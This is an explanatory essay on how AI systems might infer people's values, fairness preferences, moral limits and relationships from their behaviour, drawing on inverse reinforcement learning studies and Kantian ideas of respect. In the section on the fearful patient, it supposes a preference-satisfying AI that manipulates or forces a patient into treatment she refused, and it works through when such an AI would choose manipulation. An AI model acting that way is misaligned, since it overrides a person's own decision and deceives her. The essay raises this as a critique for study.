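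So the test shows that an agent with a higher number gives more away, but not that Latino players would give away more money than White players. Oliveira and colleagues suggest asking people to play the donation game to find out. They point out that one setting may give a poor picture of a culture. Maasai men, for example, play a standard trust game differently when the experimenter describes it in terms of a local tradition of gifts.

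### Should an AI help as much as the people around it?

Oliveira and colleagues argue that an AI should learn its values from the community it works in, because what is acceptable in one culture may not be in another. In its press release on the study, the University of Washington (2025) says that an AI trained on the whole internet won't work equally well for everyone. An AI that kept observing people could also adapt as their culture changed. The approach is based on how children learn as they grow up. In I-LABS's *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn*, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, one of the researchers, says that children's values are "more 'caught' than 'taught'".

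A group's average may describe few of its members. If one player in four shares an onion for every soup and the rest share none, the average is 0.25, though no player shares at that rate. In both groups the standard deviation was larger than the average, so individuals varied a great deal. In the preprint, Oliveira and colleagues report that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in helping. An assistant could therefore predict very little about a user's generosity from her ethnicity alone.

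The averages also mix culture with gender. Men shared more than women, and 48% of the Latino players were men, compared with 22% of the White players. The cultural difference remained when the researchers controlled for gender, but the recordings used to train the AIs kept the original mix of men and women. Part of the difference between the two AIs may therefore come from gender.

Players also had little at stake, since they received $2 for about ten minutes however many soups they delivered. Oliveira and colleagues accept that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. People also don't always endorse what they do. A player in a hurry may miss a call for help and regret it afterwards, but an AI that learned from her behavior would notice every call and ignore it.

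The case for learning locally is strongest for conventions, such as how to greet someone or which gifts are polite, because the right answer depends on what people expect. It is weaker for how much to help, because a man who has fallen in the street needs help just as much in a neighbourhood where people usually walk past.

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could learn prejudice in the same way, and suggest filters to stop it from learning or acting on discriminatory behaviour. But a filter needs a standard that doesn't come from the behaviour it is filtering. If designers are willing to overrule a group's prejudice, they need a reason not to overrule its indifference to others as well.

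An AI that learns from a group's behaviour also learns the group's self-interest. In the donation game, the AI that learned from Latino players gave nearly four times as much weight to its own money as to the other agent's. People have good reasons to keep some of their money, such as rent, but an AI usually doesn't. An AI that spends a woman's money for her does need to know how much she would give away. But if she wouldn't carry a neighbour's shopping upstairs because of her bad back, that is no reason for a robot to refuse. Instead of having the AI learn how much weight to give others, designers can set the weight, as Villin and Dimitrakakis did with their AI cook.

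### Choosing one drink for two guests

An AI that helps several people also has to choose between them. *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020) used IRL to infer how people make such choices when they have nothing to gain. Participants imagined managing a hotel and serving one drink to two guests. They saw 20 sets of four drinks, with numbers showing how much each guest would enjoy each drink. In one set, four different rules each pick a different drink.

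| Drink | Enjoyment of guests A and B | Total | Worse-off guest | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 (in either order) | 7 | 3 | Most equal |
| 2 | 5 and 8 | 13 | 5 | Best for the worse-off guest |
| 3 | 4 and 11 | 15 | 4 | Greatest total |
| 4 | 12 and 2 | 14 | 2 | Best for the happiest guest |

The researchers scored every drink under each rule and divided each score by the best score in the set. They then looked for the mixture of rules that made each participant's choices most likely under a softmax choice model.

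The worst-off rule best described 30 of the 36 people in the basic version. When a robot was the manager, the rule best described between 63% and 83% of participants, depending on whether the guests were friends, strangers or neither. In another version, 33 people learned that they would be one of the two guests, but not which one. The rule then fitted only 48% of them, and more people favoured the greatest total or the happiest guest, with one explaining that "one of us might as well be very happy".

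When the researchers fitted a single mixture to everyone in the basic version, the worst-off rule received all the weight. This probably overstates how exclusively people follow that rule. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 also fixed the choice noise at a high level. For the set in the table, the model predicts that someone who cares only about the worse-off guest will choose drink 2 just 33% of the time. When people choose more consistently than the model allows, it tends to put all the weight on whichever rule best separates their choices from the alternatives. Someone who gave the worst-off rule 60% of the weight and the total 40% would also choose drink 2, but the model would fit that choice best by giving the total no weight.

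A separate comparison with random choices avoids this problem and supports the main finding. The worst-off rule matched the choices best, but the greatest-total and equality rules also matched them far better than chance. People's choices also depend on the setting. Gates and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel on dividing fruit between two people, in which 82% of participants favoured the worse-off person when the two needed the fruit for their health, compared with 28% when it was only a matter of taste.

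Another 45 people served the same guests two or three drinks in a row. Serving drink 2 twice gives the guests totals of 10 and 16. Serving drink 3 and then drink 4 gives them 16 and 13, so the worse-off guest ends up with 13 instead of 10. The participants' choices fitted the worst-off rule best when the researchers applied it to the running totals. An observer that judged each round separately could see a manager choose the drink with the greatest total, then the drink that made one guest happiest, and miss that she was looking after the worse-off guest across both rounds.

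### Why a welfare weight cannot express these rules

If the manager gives both guests the same welfare weight, she picks drink 3, which has the highest total. No other fixed weights make her pick drink 2 either. Drink 2 gives guest A 1 more than drink 3 and guest B 3 less, so for her to prefer it, A's weight would have to be more than three times B's. It gives A 7 less than drink 4 and B 6 more, so B's weight would also have to be greater than A's. Both conditions can hold only if both weights are negative, and then she would pick drink 1, which is worse for both guests.

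The worst-off rule avoids the contradiction because its weight moves to whichever guest is worse off under each option. Dislike of inequality between oneself and another person similarly makes the weight depend on who is worse off. An observer that assumed fixed weights would see the manager favour A in some sets and B in others. It would probably conclude that she cared about both guests equally but chose carelessly, and it would wrongly expect drink 3.

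Economists express several of these rules with one formula, the power mean:

group welfare = ((u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

Here u₁ to uₙ are the amounts that n people get, and p sets how much extra weight goes to those who get less. As *Optimal Voting* (2026) explains, p = 1 gives the average, which ranks options in the same order as the total. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which ranks options by the product of everyone's amounts. At minus infinity only the worst-off person counts, and at plus infinity only the best-off. For the four drinks, a manager with p = 1 or p = 0 picks drink 3, one with p below about −0.5 picks drink 2, and one with p = 2 picks drink 4. A manager wouldn't pick drink 1 at any value of p.

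An observer can infer p from behaviour. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) study an observer that knows how policies would affect each person and sees how a policymaker rates or compares the policies. They prove that the number of examples the observer needs grows only polynomially, even if the policymaker's judgments are noisy.

People's judgments may also depend on how many others are involved. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) asked participants to choose the best compromise between three groups. In one example, one proposal saves two groups $101 each on a medical visit and the third group $1, while another saves each group $51. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings, but the second has the larger product. When the sum and the product favored different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with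 the larger product. The language models tested, including GPT-4, often judged differently from people.

This is consistent with Gates and colleagues' view that people give extra weight to those who get less, but it doesn't show how much extra. In the medical example, the worst-off rule also picks the second proposal. For the drinks, the product picks drink 3 (44 against 40 for drink 2), but most of Gates's participants followed the worst-off rule more closely.

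The product has an advantage when the observer can't compare people's units. If we triple all of guest A's numbers, every product triples and drink 3 still wins. The worst-off rule switches from drink 2 to drink 3, because B is now the worse-off guest under both drinks. The product still needs a zero point for each guest, because adding the same amount to all of A's numbers can change which drink wins.

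*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) separates learning what each party wants from choosing how to combine their wishes. Data can show what each party wants and how people combine wishes, but Gates and colleagues note that it isn't clear decision-makers should automatically combine them the same way. They tested only two guests and don't know whether their finding holds for large groups. Suppose a hotel has 100 guests, and one drink gives 99 of them 12 and the last one 4, while another gives everybody 5. Under the worst-off rule, the hotel would serve the second drink, so 99 people would each lose 7 to spare one person a loss of 1.

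## Respect as a limit on action, or as part of a relationship

The rules for choosing a drink and welfare weights both start from how good an outcome is for each person, such as how much a guest would enjoy the drink. Many philosophers think respect is different from giving weight to people's welfare. For example, a hotel manager who secretly reads a guest's diary fails to respect him, even if he is no worse off.

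### Kinds of respect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003, revised August 2026) describes several ways to classify respect, including the four kinds that the philosopher Stephen Hudson distinguished in 1980.

| Kind | Example | Does it come in degrees? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | Admiring a colleague's scholarship | Yes |
| Obstacle | Being wary of an opponent's strong backhand | Yes |
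| Directive | Keeping to the terms of an agreement | No |
| Institutional | Standing when a judge enters the court | Yes |

None of these kinds of respect requires wanting the other person to do well. A barrister can stand for a judge she hopes will fall ill, and keep an agreement with a rival she would like to ruin. Robin Dillon later added care respect, in which we cherish something as valuable and fragile and act out of concern for it. Care respect is the closest of these to putting a positive weight on another's welfare.

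Philosophers most often discuss the respect we owe people simply because they are people. Kant held that a person is an end in itself, which puts an absolute limit on how others may treat them. We may use other people's work and talents, but we may never treat people as if only their usefulness mattered. Kant also contrasted dignity with price. We can sensibly exchange something that has a price for something worth more, but a person has dignity, and no gain makes up for violating it. Enough benefit to others can always outweigh Freeman's respect coefficient, so it gives people a price in this sense, though a high one.

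Kant also separated respect from love. He described the duty of love as a duty to make other people's ends one's own, which resembles a positive welfare weight, and the duty of respect as a duty never to degrade others to mere means. A father who reads his daughter's messages because he worries about her has plenty of love in Kant's sense but too little respect. A clerk who cares nothing for his customers but never deceives them shows respect without love.

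Philosophers disagree about how far respect extends. Some think it only forbids certain acts, such as humiliating people or interfering with their decisions. Others think it also requires us to help people pursue their ends, which makes part of their welfare a matter of respect. Philosophers have also long disputed whether a theory that judges actions by their consequences can accommodate respect. Critics say that such a theory requires us to treat someone as a mere means whenever doing so produces the most good. Defenders say that it can accommodate respect, and some think it explains the duty better than Kant did.

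Whichever view is right, respectful behaviour does not prove respect, just as stepping aside at a door does not prove care. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a teenager who disdains adults but is polite to her friend's parents because she wants the car. Joel Feinberg used the German word *Respekt* for a watchful attitude that includes fear, such as a child may have towards an abusive parent.

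### The patient who is afraid

Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, uses Kant's view to argue against Russell's proposal that an AI should infer people's preferences and help satisfy them. Her example is a patient who declines a treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows the treatment would serve her overall good. Wright argues that under the economic model of choice, the refusal can only be a mistake that better information would correct. On the Kantian account, the patient gives in to her fear even though she knows what she ought to do and has no false beliefs.

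Wright worries that a preference-satisfying AI would conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate her into having it. A Kantian AI would assume that she wants to be happy and needs the treatment to be happy, but it would not assume that she has chosen the treatment. It would first respect her decision, and then help her overcome her fear.

IRL can use explanations other than the one Wright attacks. Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, for example, modelled people who know the facts but plan badly. But this makes Wright's worry more pressing, because an AI that has classified the refusal as an error has a reason to get round it.

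Russell's AI is supposed to be uncertain about what people want, which gives it a reason to ask them before acting. That may not protect this patient, because the AI treats her answer as evidence. If frightened people refuse treatment just as often when it would benefit them as when it wouldn't, the AI can't learn anything about her interests from her refusal. For Wright, her refusal is a decision that the AI has to respect.

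Defenders of the preference model can reply that the patient cares about how things happen as well as what happens. Suppose the treatment is worth 10 to her. If the AI talks to her openly, she has a 40% chance of agreeing, so talking is worth 4. If it hints that her children will never forgive her, she is certain to agree, so manipulation is worth 10. But if she dislikes being manipulated enough to subtract 8, manipulation is worth only 2, and the AI talks to her openly.

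Wright anticipates something like this when she says that an AI facing strong preferences against manipulation would at best treat the patient like a child who refuses her medicine. The example supports part of her complaint. If the treatment is worth 100, talking scores 40 and manipulation scores 92, so the AI manipulates the patient despite the penalty. The designers could make the penalty infinite, but they would then have written a limit into the utility function and conceded that respect shouldn't be traded off against other benefits.

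The Kantian AI has difficulties too. It must distinguish a refusal it should respect from one made in confusion by, say, a patient with a high fever. It also needs a definition of manipulation in order to avoid it, since telling her "your children would be very upset" may be either a trick or a fact she would want to consider.

### What the richer utility costs

A utility function that covers how outcomes come about, as well as the outcomes themselves, contains many more numbers. Suppose four outcomes matter to the patient, and the AI can bring about each one by asking her, persuading her or tricking her. The observer has to infer four numbers if her utility depends only on the outcome, and twelve if it also depends on the method. If nobody has ever tricked her, her past behaviour gives no direct evidence about the four numbers for outcomes reached by tricking her.

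If the observer assumes that each route adds or subtracts the same amount whatever the outcome, that leaves seven numbers, four for outcomes and three for routes. But the assumption fails for someone who would hate being tricked into an operation and love being tricked into her own surprise party.

If utility can depend on everything that has happened, we can find a utility function to fit any behaviour. For example, we can assign 1 to the exact sequence of actions a person took and 0 to every other sequence. This function fits everything she has done, but we can't use it to predict what she will do next.

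The usual remedy for ambiguity is to watch the same person in a second, sufficiently different environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds methods for choosing which environments to observe, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need. To use this remedy here, though, each state would have to include how the person got there. Villin and Dimitrakakis's kitchen had 3,420 states and five actions. Recording just one cook's last three actions would multiply the number of states by 125, to 427,500.

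So the reply to Wright succeeds in principle, but observers can use it only if they assume in advance which features of a route matter. One such assumption is a limit, which replaces a large table of numbers with a short list of things the person will not do.

### Inferring a limit

Engineers already infer limits from behaviour, for practical reasons. Liu, Xu and Liu (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as using expert demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints that the experts follow. Scobee and Sastry (2019) proposed an early method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that a requirement such as not hitting pedestrians is more naturally a hard constraint on a self-driving car than a penalty in its reward.

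The basic idea is to look for actions that would have benefited the person but that they didn't take. Suppose a woman walks to the station every morning. Cutting across her neighbour's garden would take 3 minutes, the pavement takes 8, and the river path takes 10. She always uses the pavement. If she wants to get there quickly, something must be keeping her out of the garden. The river path is slower, so her wish to get there quickly is enough to explain why she avoids it.

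*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a game between two parts of a program. One part selects a limit that the program's own behaviour breaks more than the expert's does. The other finds the most rewarding behaviour within that limit. The two parts repeat these steps, and the program keeps the limit that does best on demonstrations it has set aside.

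This can produce limits that are far too strict. If the learner sometimes tries every possible action, the program does best by forbidding everything the expert did not do, including taking the river path. Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by using several tasks that share one limit. When the woman takes the path to a shop by the river, the observer learns that she is free to use it. If the quickest way to the shop is also through the garden and she avoids it again, the observer has stronger evidence of a limit there.

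In the calculation, a limit works much like a weight. The program subtracts a multiplier times the violations from the reward, and raises the multiplier until the violations fall to the permitted level. On an ordinary morning, cutting through the garden saves the woman 5 minutes, so a multiplier just above 5 keeps her out. If the short cut would let her catch a flight she would otherwise miss, and that is worth 60 minutes to her, the multiplier has to exceed 60. Kim and colleagues let the multiplier differ from task to task. An observer that fitted one ordinary reward function to all her walks would have to use a single penalty.

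Other researchers disagree about whether limits need this separate treatment. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accepts that a learned penalty can produce safe behaviour, but argues that rewards transfer efficiently to new tasks only if the model represents safety explicitly. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask whether an observer could avoid the complexity of inferring constraints separately by building them into the reward. In their experiments, they find a trade-off between simpler inference and generalising to new environments.

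Finding the exact limit takes a lot of evidence. Kim and colleagues show that an observer can identify it from as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, provided that the limit lowers the expert's reward in every one. The simulated kitchen would need 17,100 such policies. Kim and colleagues regard exact recovery as the wrong goal for realistic problems. For a single task, they instead prove that the learned behaviour earns at least as much reward as the expert's and, after enough rounds, breaks the true limit hardly any more than the expert does.

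To use the method, the observer also needs to know what the woman wants. She may stay out of the garden because she dislikes mud, in which case the observer has mistaken part of her reward for a limit. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) takes the reward as known because many combinations of rewards and constraints produce the same behaviour. It also predicts that if the experts perform badly, its method will infer nonexistent constraints that make their behaviour look optimal. For example, if the woman had never noticed the gap in the hedge, the method would credit her with respecting her neighbour's property.

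### Learning penalties from demonstrations

People break some rules in an emergency, such as a speed limit on the way to hospital. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, describe a method for such cases. They treat a constraint as a penalty, so that

reward the agent acts on = known reward − penalty.

The experiments tested the method on simulated agents crossing a grid of 81 squares. Each move up, down or sideways subtracts 4 from an agent's reward, a diagonal move subtracts about 5.7, and reaching the goal adds 10. Some squares, directions and colours carry a penalty of 50, which the observer doesn't know about. The observer has to estimate 92 possible penalties, one for each square, direction and colour category.

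The observer applies the softmax rule to whole paths. Like the program that learned from onion sharing, it adjusts its estimates until the behaviour they predict matches the demonstrations. If agents enter a square less often than predicted, it raises the penalty for that square, and if they enter it more often, it lowers the penalty.

Glazier and colleagues also convert each penalty into a probability that the square is off limits:

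probability = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − penalty / σ)),

where σ measures how widely the rewards vary. A penalty of σ gives 50%, and a penalty of 3σ gives 88%. We should not take these numbers literally, because a square with no penalty at all still gets 27%. They are more useful for ranking squares.

To compare their method with Scobee and Sastry's, Glazier and colleagues counted a square as forbidden if its score was at least 0.6, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.4σ or more. On the same grid, without random errors, their method reproduced the demonstrated behaviour about as well as Scobee and Sastry's and inferred about as many false constraints or fewer. A companion paper, *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), reports that the advantage appeared when there were few demonstrations.

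Other tests used random grids with six forbidden squares. In some of these tests, 10% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. False constraints became much rarer as the number of demonstrations grew towards 100. In a final test, the observer learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid and applied them to a new grid, where it received 50 more demonstrations. Over 50 such pairs of grids, it learned faster and earned more reward than an observer that started afresh on the new grid. Part of this advantage may come from having seen twice as many demonstrations.

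The 2022 paper counts only constraints that the observer wrongly adds, not those it misses. Glazier and colleagues explain that if no sensible path goes near a forbidden corner, the observer cannot learn from the demonstrations that the corner is forbidden.

All the demonstrators were simulated agents with known goals, so these results don't show how well the method would recover the rules that people live by. They also don't show whether a penalty is really a limit. A penalty of 50 equals about twelve moves, and a detour around one square rarely takes that many in a grid this small, so the simulated agents behaved almost as if they couldn't enter the penalized squares.

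### A weight or a limit?

Suppose a woman turns down every offer that would harm a colleague, and the most tempting offer would have gained her 20 times what he would have lost. Any weight above 20 on his losses explains her refusals, and so does a rule against harming him. The table shows what she would do under each of four explanations if she always takes her best permitted option.

| Her gain for each unit he loses | Weight of 10 | Weight of 25 | Weight of 100 | Limit |
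|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 20 | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 50 | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| 200 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

Seeing her refuse the offer of 20 a hundred times would not help distinguish an absolute limit from a high weight. The observer needs to see how she responds to a higher offer. If she accepts, and not by mistake, she has no absolute limit, but a refusal could still come from an even higher weight.

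How much a refusal should raise the observer's belief in a limit depends on which weights it thought possible. Suppose it begins with a 50% belief in a limit and spreads the other 50% evenly on a logarithmic scale over weights from 1 to 10,000, so that 1 to 10 is as likely as 10 to 100. Its belief in a limit rises to 60% after she has refused everything up to 20 to 1, and to 80% after she has refused everything up to 1,000 to 1. If the observer had allowed for weights up to a million, refusals up to 1,000 to 1 would have raised its belief only to 67%.

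The difference hardly matters if the assistant will never face offers above 20 to 1. But if it will act for her when much more is at stake, assuming a weight of 25 might lead it to sell the colleague's secrets for a high enough offer.

High ratios can be tested with small risks instead of large stakes. If the woman gains 0.5 by taking a one-in-a-thousand chance that her colleague loses 1 unit, she has accepted a ratio of 500 to 1. The random errors in Glazier and colleagues' grid create the same kind of small risk. If a failed move is equally likely to go in any of eight directions, an agent next to a penalised square has a 1 in 80 chance of ending up on it. With a penalty of 50, the expected loss is about 0.6, much less than the loss from an extra move. With a penalty of 500, it is more than 6, so the agent would make an extra move to keep its distance.

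By this test, hardly anyone has an absolute limit on causing harm, since most of us drive to the shops at some tiny risk of killing a pedestrian. A Kantian could answer that the limit forbids using people as mere means, which a careful driver doesn't do, rather than taking small risks. So the observer has to know what a limit is supposed to cover before testing for it.

Some limits can also be visible in behaviour when very little is at stake. If the hotel guest would never find out about the diary and would lose nothing, a weight on his losses multiplies zero. A manager with no other reason to leave the diary closed would then read it out of mild curiosity, however high the weight, while one with a rule against prying would not. An observer could still explain this restraint with a weight by counting every unauthorised reading as a loss to the guest, even one that changes nothing he notices,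 but it would then be using the richer utility function, which has extra numbers to infer.

Another test distinguishes a rule about one's own conduct from a wish for less of that conduct overall. Suppose a woman could stop two other people from lying by telling one lie herself. She would tell it if she put a large negative value on every lie, whoever tells it, because one lie is fewer than two, but she would refuse if her rule were that she must not lie.

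### Two people sharing a dish

Many limits apply only between certain people. We may eat from a sister's plate but not from an accountant's. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, extend the inverse planning used for helpers and hinderers to cover such cases. They treat a relationship as part of the surroundings, like a wall or a long walk, that makes some actions harder. Their formula is

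discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ.

Risk measures how far an act exposes two people to each other, for example through saliva, touch or a secret. Intimacy runs from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the closest. Discomfort falls as intimacy rises and disappears when intimacy reaches 1, with the exponent γ setting the shape of the decline. The two people choose an action together. Its utility is how much they want the result times how fully the action achieves it, minus effort and discomfort, each multiplied by its own weight.

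In one of their stories, two people at brunch wonder whether to order a stack of pancakes after their main dishes. They can skip the pancakes, fetch clean utensils from across the restaurant and eat from separate plates, or eat from the stack with their used forks. The table uses weights close to those fitted in the first experiment (9 for the food, 3.6 for effort and 4.2 for discomfort, with γ = 0.7). The other numbers are invented. The pair's desire for pancakes is 0.5, fetching utensils takes an effort of 0.5, and sharing forks carries a risk of 0.8. Colleagues have an intimacy of 0.1 and close friends 0.9.

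| Action | Utility for colleagues | Chance | Utility for close friends | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the pancakes | 0 | 5% | 0 | 2% |
| Fetch clean utensils | 2.7 | 75% | 2.7 | 24% |
| Share with used forks | 1.4 | 20% | 3.8 | 74% |

An observer that initially thought the two were equally likely to be colleagues or close friends would be 79% sure they were friends after seeing them share forks. If clean utensils had been on the table and had taken no effort to use, the observer would be 89% sure, because the pair would have had no practical reason to share.

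In this model, closeness changes a weight but sets no limit. If the utensils were far enough away, even the colleagues would probably use the same stack. An observer that inferred a strict rule against sharing from seeing them fetch clean forks every day would wrongly predict what they would do when the cutlery ran out.

### How well the model matched people's judgements

Chen and colleagues ran six preregistered experiments with 1,554 adults in the United States. Participants read short stories in which two people avoided sharing food, shared it in a way that kept some distance, or shared it in a more exposed way. Depending on the experiment, participants knew either the pair's relationship or how much the pair wanted the food, and judged the other before and after learning what the pair did. In four of the experiments, they also judged how difficult the less exposed option had been.

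A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, listed other things the pair might have done and rated every action for effort, risk and how well it achieved the goal. The inverse-planning model then worked out what the chosen action implied. Chen and colleagues compared the full model with two reduced versions. One left out discomfort, as earlier inverse-planning models did. The other included only discomfort, so it treated a shared fork as a direct sign of closeness, regardless of hunger or effort.

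| What participants judged | Correlation with the full model |
|---|---|
| Desire for food, and sometimes the surroundings | 0.991 |
| Relationship, from food sharing, and sometimes the surroundings | 0.987 |
| The same questions about touch, shared space and private information | 0.988 |

Participants thought sharing showed a stronger desire for the food when the pair had a formal relationship. They also took sharing as weaker evidence of closeness when the pair was very hungry or had no easy alternative. The version without discomfort could not infer relationships, and the version with only discomfort did not capture the effects of hunger and effort. Weights fitted to the food stories alone still gave a correlation of 0.977 on the other stories, such as those about sharing a sleeping bag or comparing salaries.

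The correlations make the model look more accurate than it was for individual answers, because they compare averages for each condition. Individual answers varied much more, and differences between stories and conditions accounted for at most half of that variation. Chen and colleagues had planned to judge the models mainly by how probable each one made participants' individual answers. They added an adjustment after seeing where the model went wrong. Under the original specification, the full model was not reliably better than the version without discomfort in two of the six experiments. In both, participants already knew the relationship and judged desire and surroundings together. The evidence that people use discomfort is strongest where participants had to infer the relationship. Even there, in one experiment, the full model only narrowly outperformed the discomfort-only version on the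 planned measure.

### Colleagues who keep their distance

The formula has no welfare weight. Chen and colleagues treat closeness and concern as separate facts about a relationship. They point out that coworkers may care a lot about each other's success while staying quite formal. An observer that confuses the two will misjudge reserved people.

For example, a woman notices that a man at work has been crying. Asking him about it would be worth 2 to him and take time worth 1 to her. It would also be uncomfortable, by 2 units if they are colleagues and 0.2 if they are close friends. She could instead quietly finish one of his reports, which would be worth as much to him and take as much of her time, but cause no discomfort. She gives his welfare a weight of 1 in both relationships, and β = 1.

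| | Colleague | Close friend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she asks him about it | 27% | 69% |
| Weight an observer infers if it ignores discomfort | 0 | 0.9 |
| Chance that she finishes the report | 73% | 73% |
| Weight the observer infers from that | 1 | 1 |

From her silence, the observer would wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about her colleague at all. The observer would judge correctly from her help with the report, because helping with it requires no closeness. To estimate a welfare weight, the observer should look at acts that don't require closeness, such as recommending someone for a job or correcting his mistake before the boss sees it.

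Her silence may even be a form of respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists keeping our distance among the many ways to respect something, along with helping it and not interfering. Kant thought friendship unites love and respect but that the two are in tension. The woman may want to comfort the man and also think his troubles are his own business. An assistant that mistook her reserve for indifference might stop telling her when he needed help, even though she was only trying not to pry.

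Closeness can mislead in the other direction, by suggesting more care than there is. Two brothers may drink from the same bottle and still cheat each other over an inheritance. In the formula, they share the bottle because their discomfort is low, and low discomfort doesn't show whether either would give up anything for the other.

Closeness and concern may not be separable. Chen and colleagues cite work by Joshua Tybur and others, who found that people are more comfortable with contact that could spread infection when they value the other person more. Tybur's explanation is that the benefits of a valued partner offset the risk. If that is right, keeping one's distance is some evidence of giving the other person a lower weight. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that people who value each other tend to become close, and that closeness reduces the discomfort. Their experiments don't decide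 between these explanations, because the researchers never asked participants how much the people in the stories cared about each other. They also studied how people interpret stories, not how colleagues and friends behave. A fair test would compare close friends with colleagues who care about each other just as much, to see whether they differ in what they are willing to share.

Which acts count as risky also varies between places. In some communities, people kiss new acquaintances on the cheek or freely discuss their salaries. All the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers told the language model to answer as a regular adult from there. An observer relying on these American ratings might mistake an ordinary greeting elsewhere for a sign of deep friendship.

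The model also treats each pair as a single agent, which assumes that both people agree on what to do. It cannot represent an act that one of them only tolerates, and Chen and colleagues note that representing reluctant or nonconsensual acts would require separate beliefs for each person. If a manager takes chips from a trainee's plate and the trainee smiles, the model will infer that they are close or that the manager was hungry. It cannot infer that the trainee minded and was afraid to say so.
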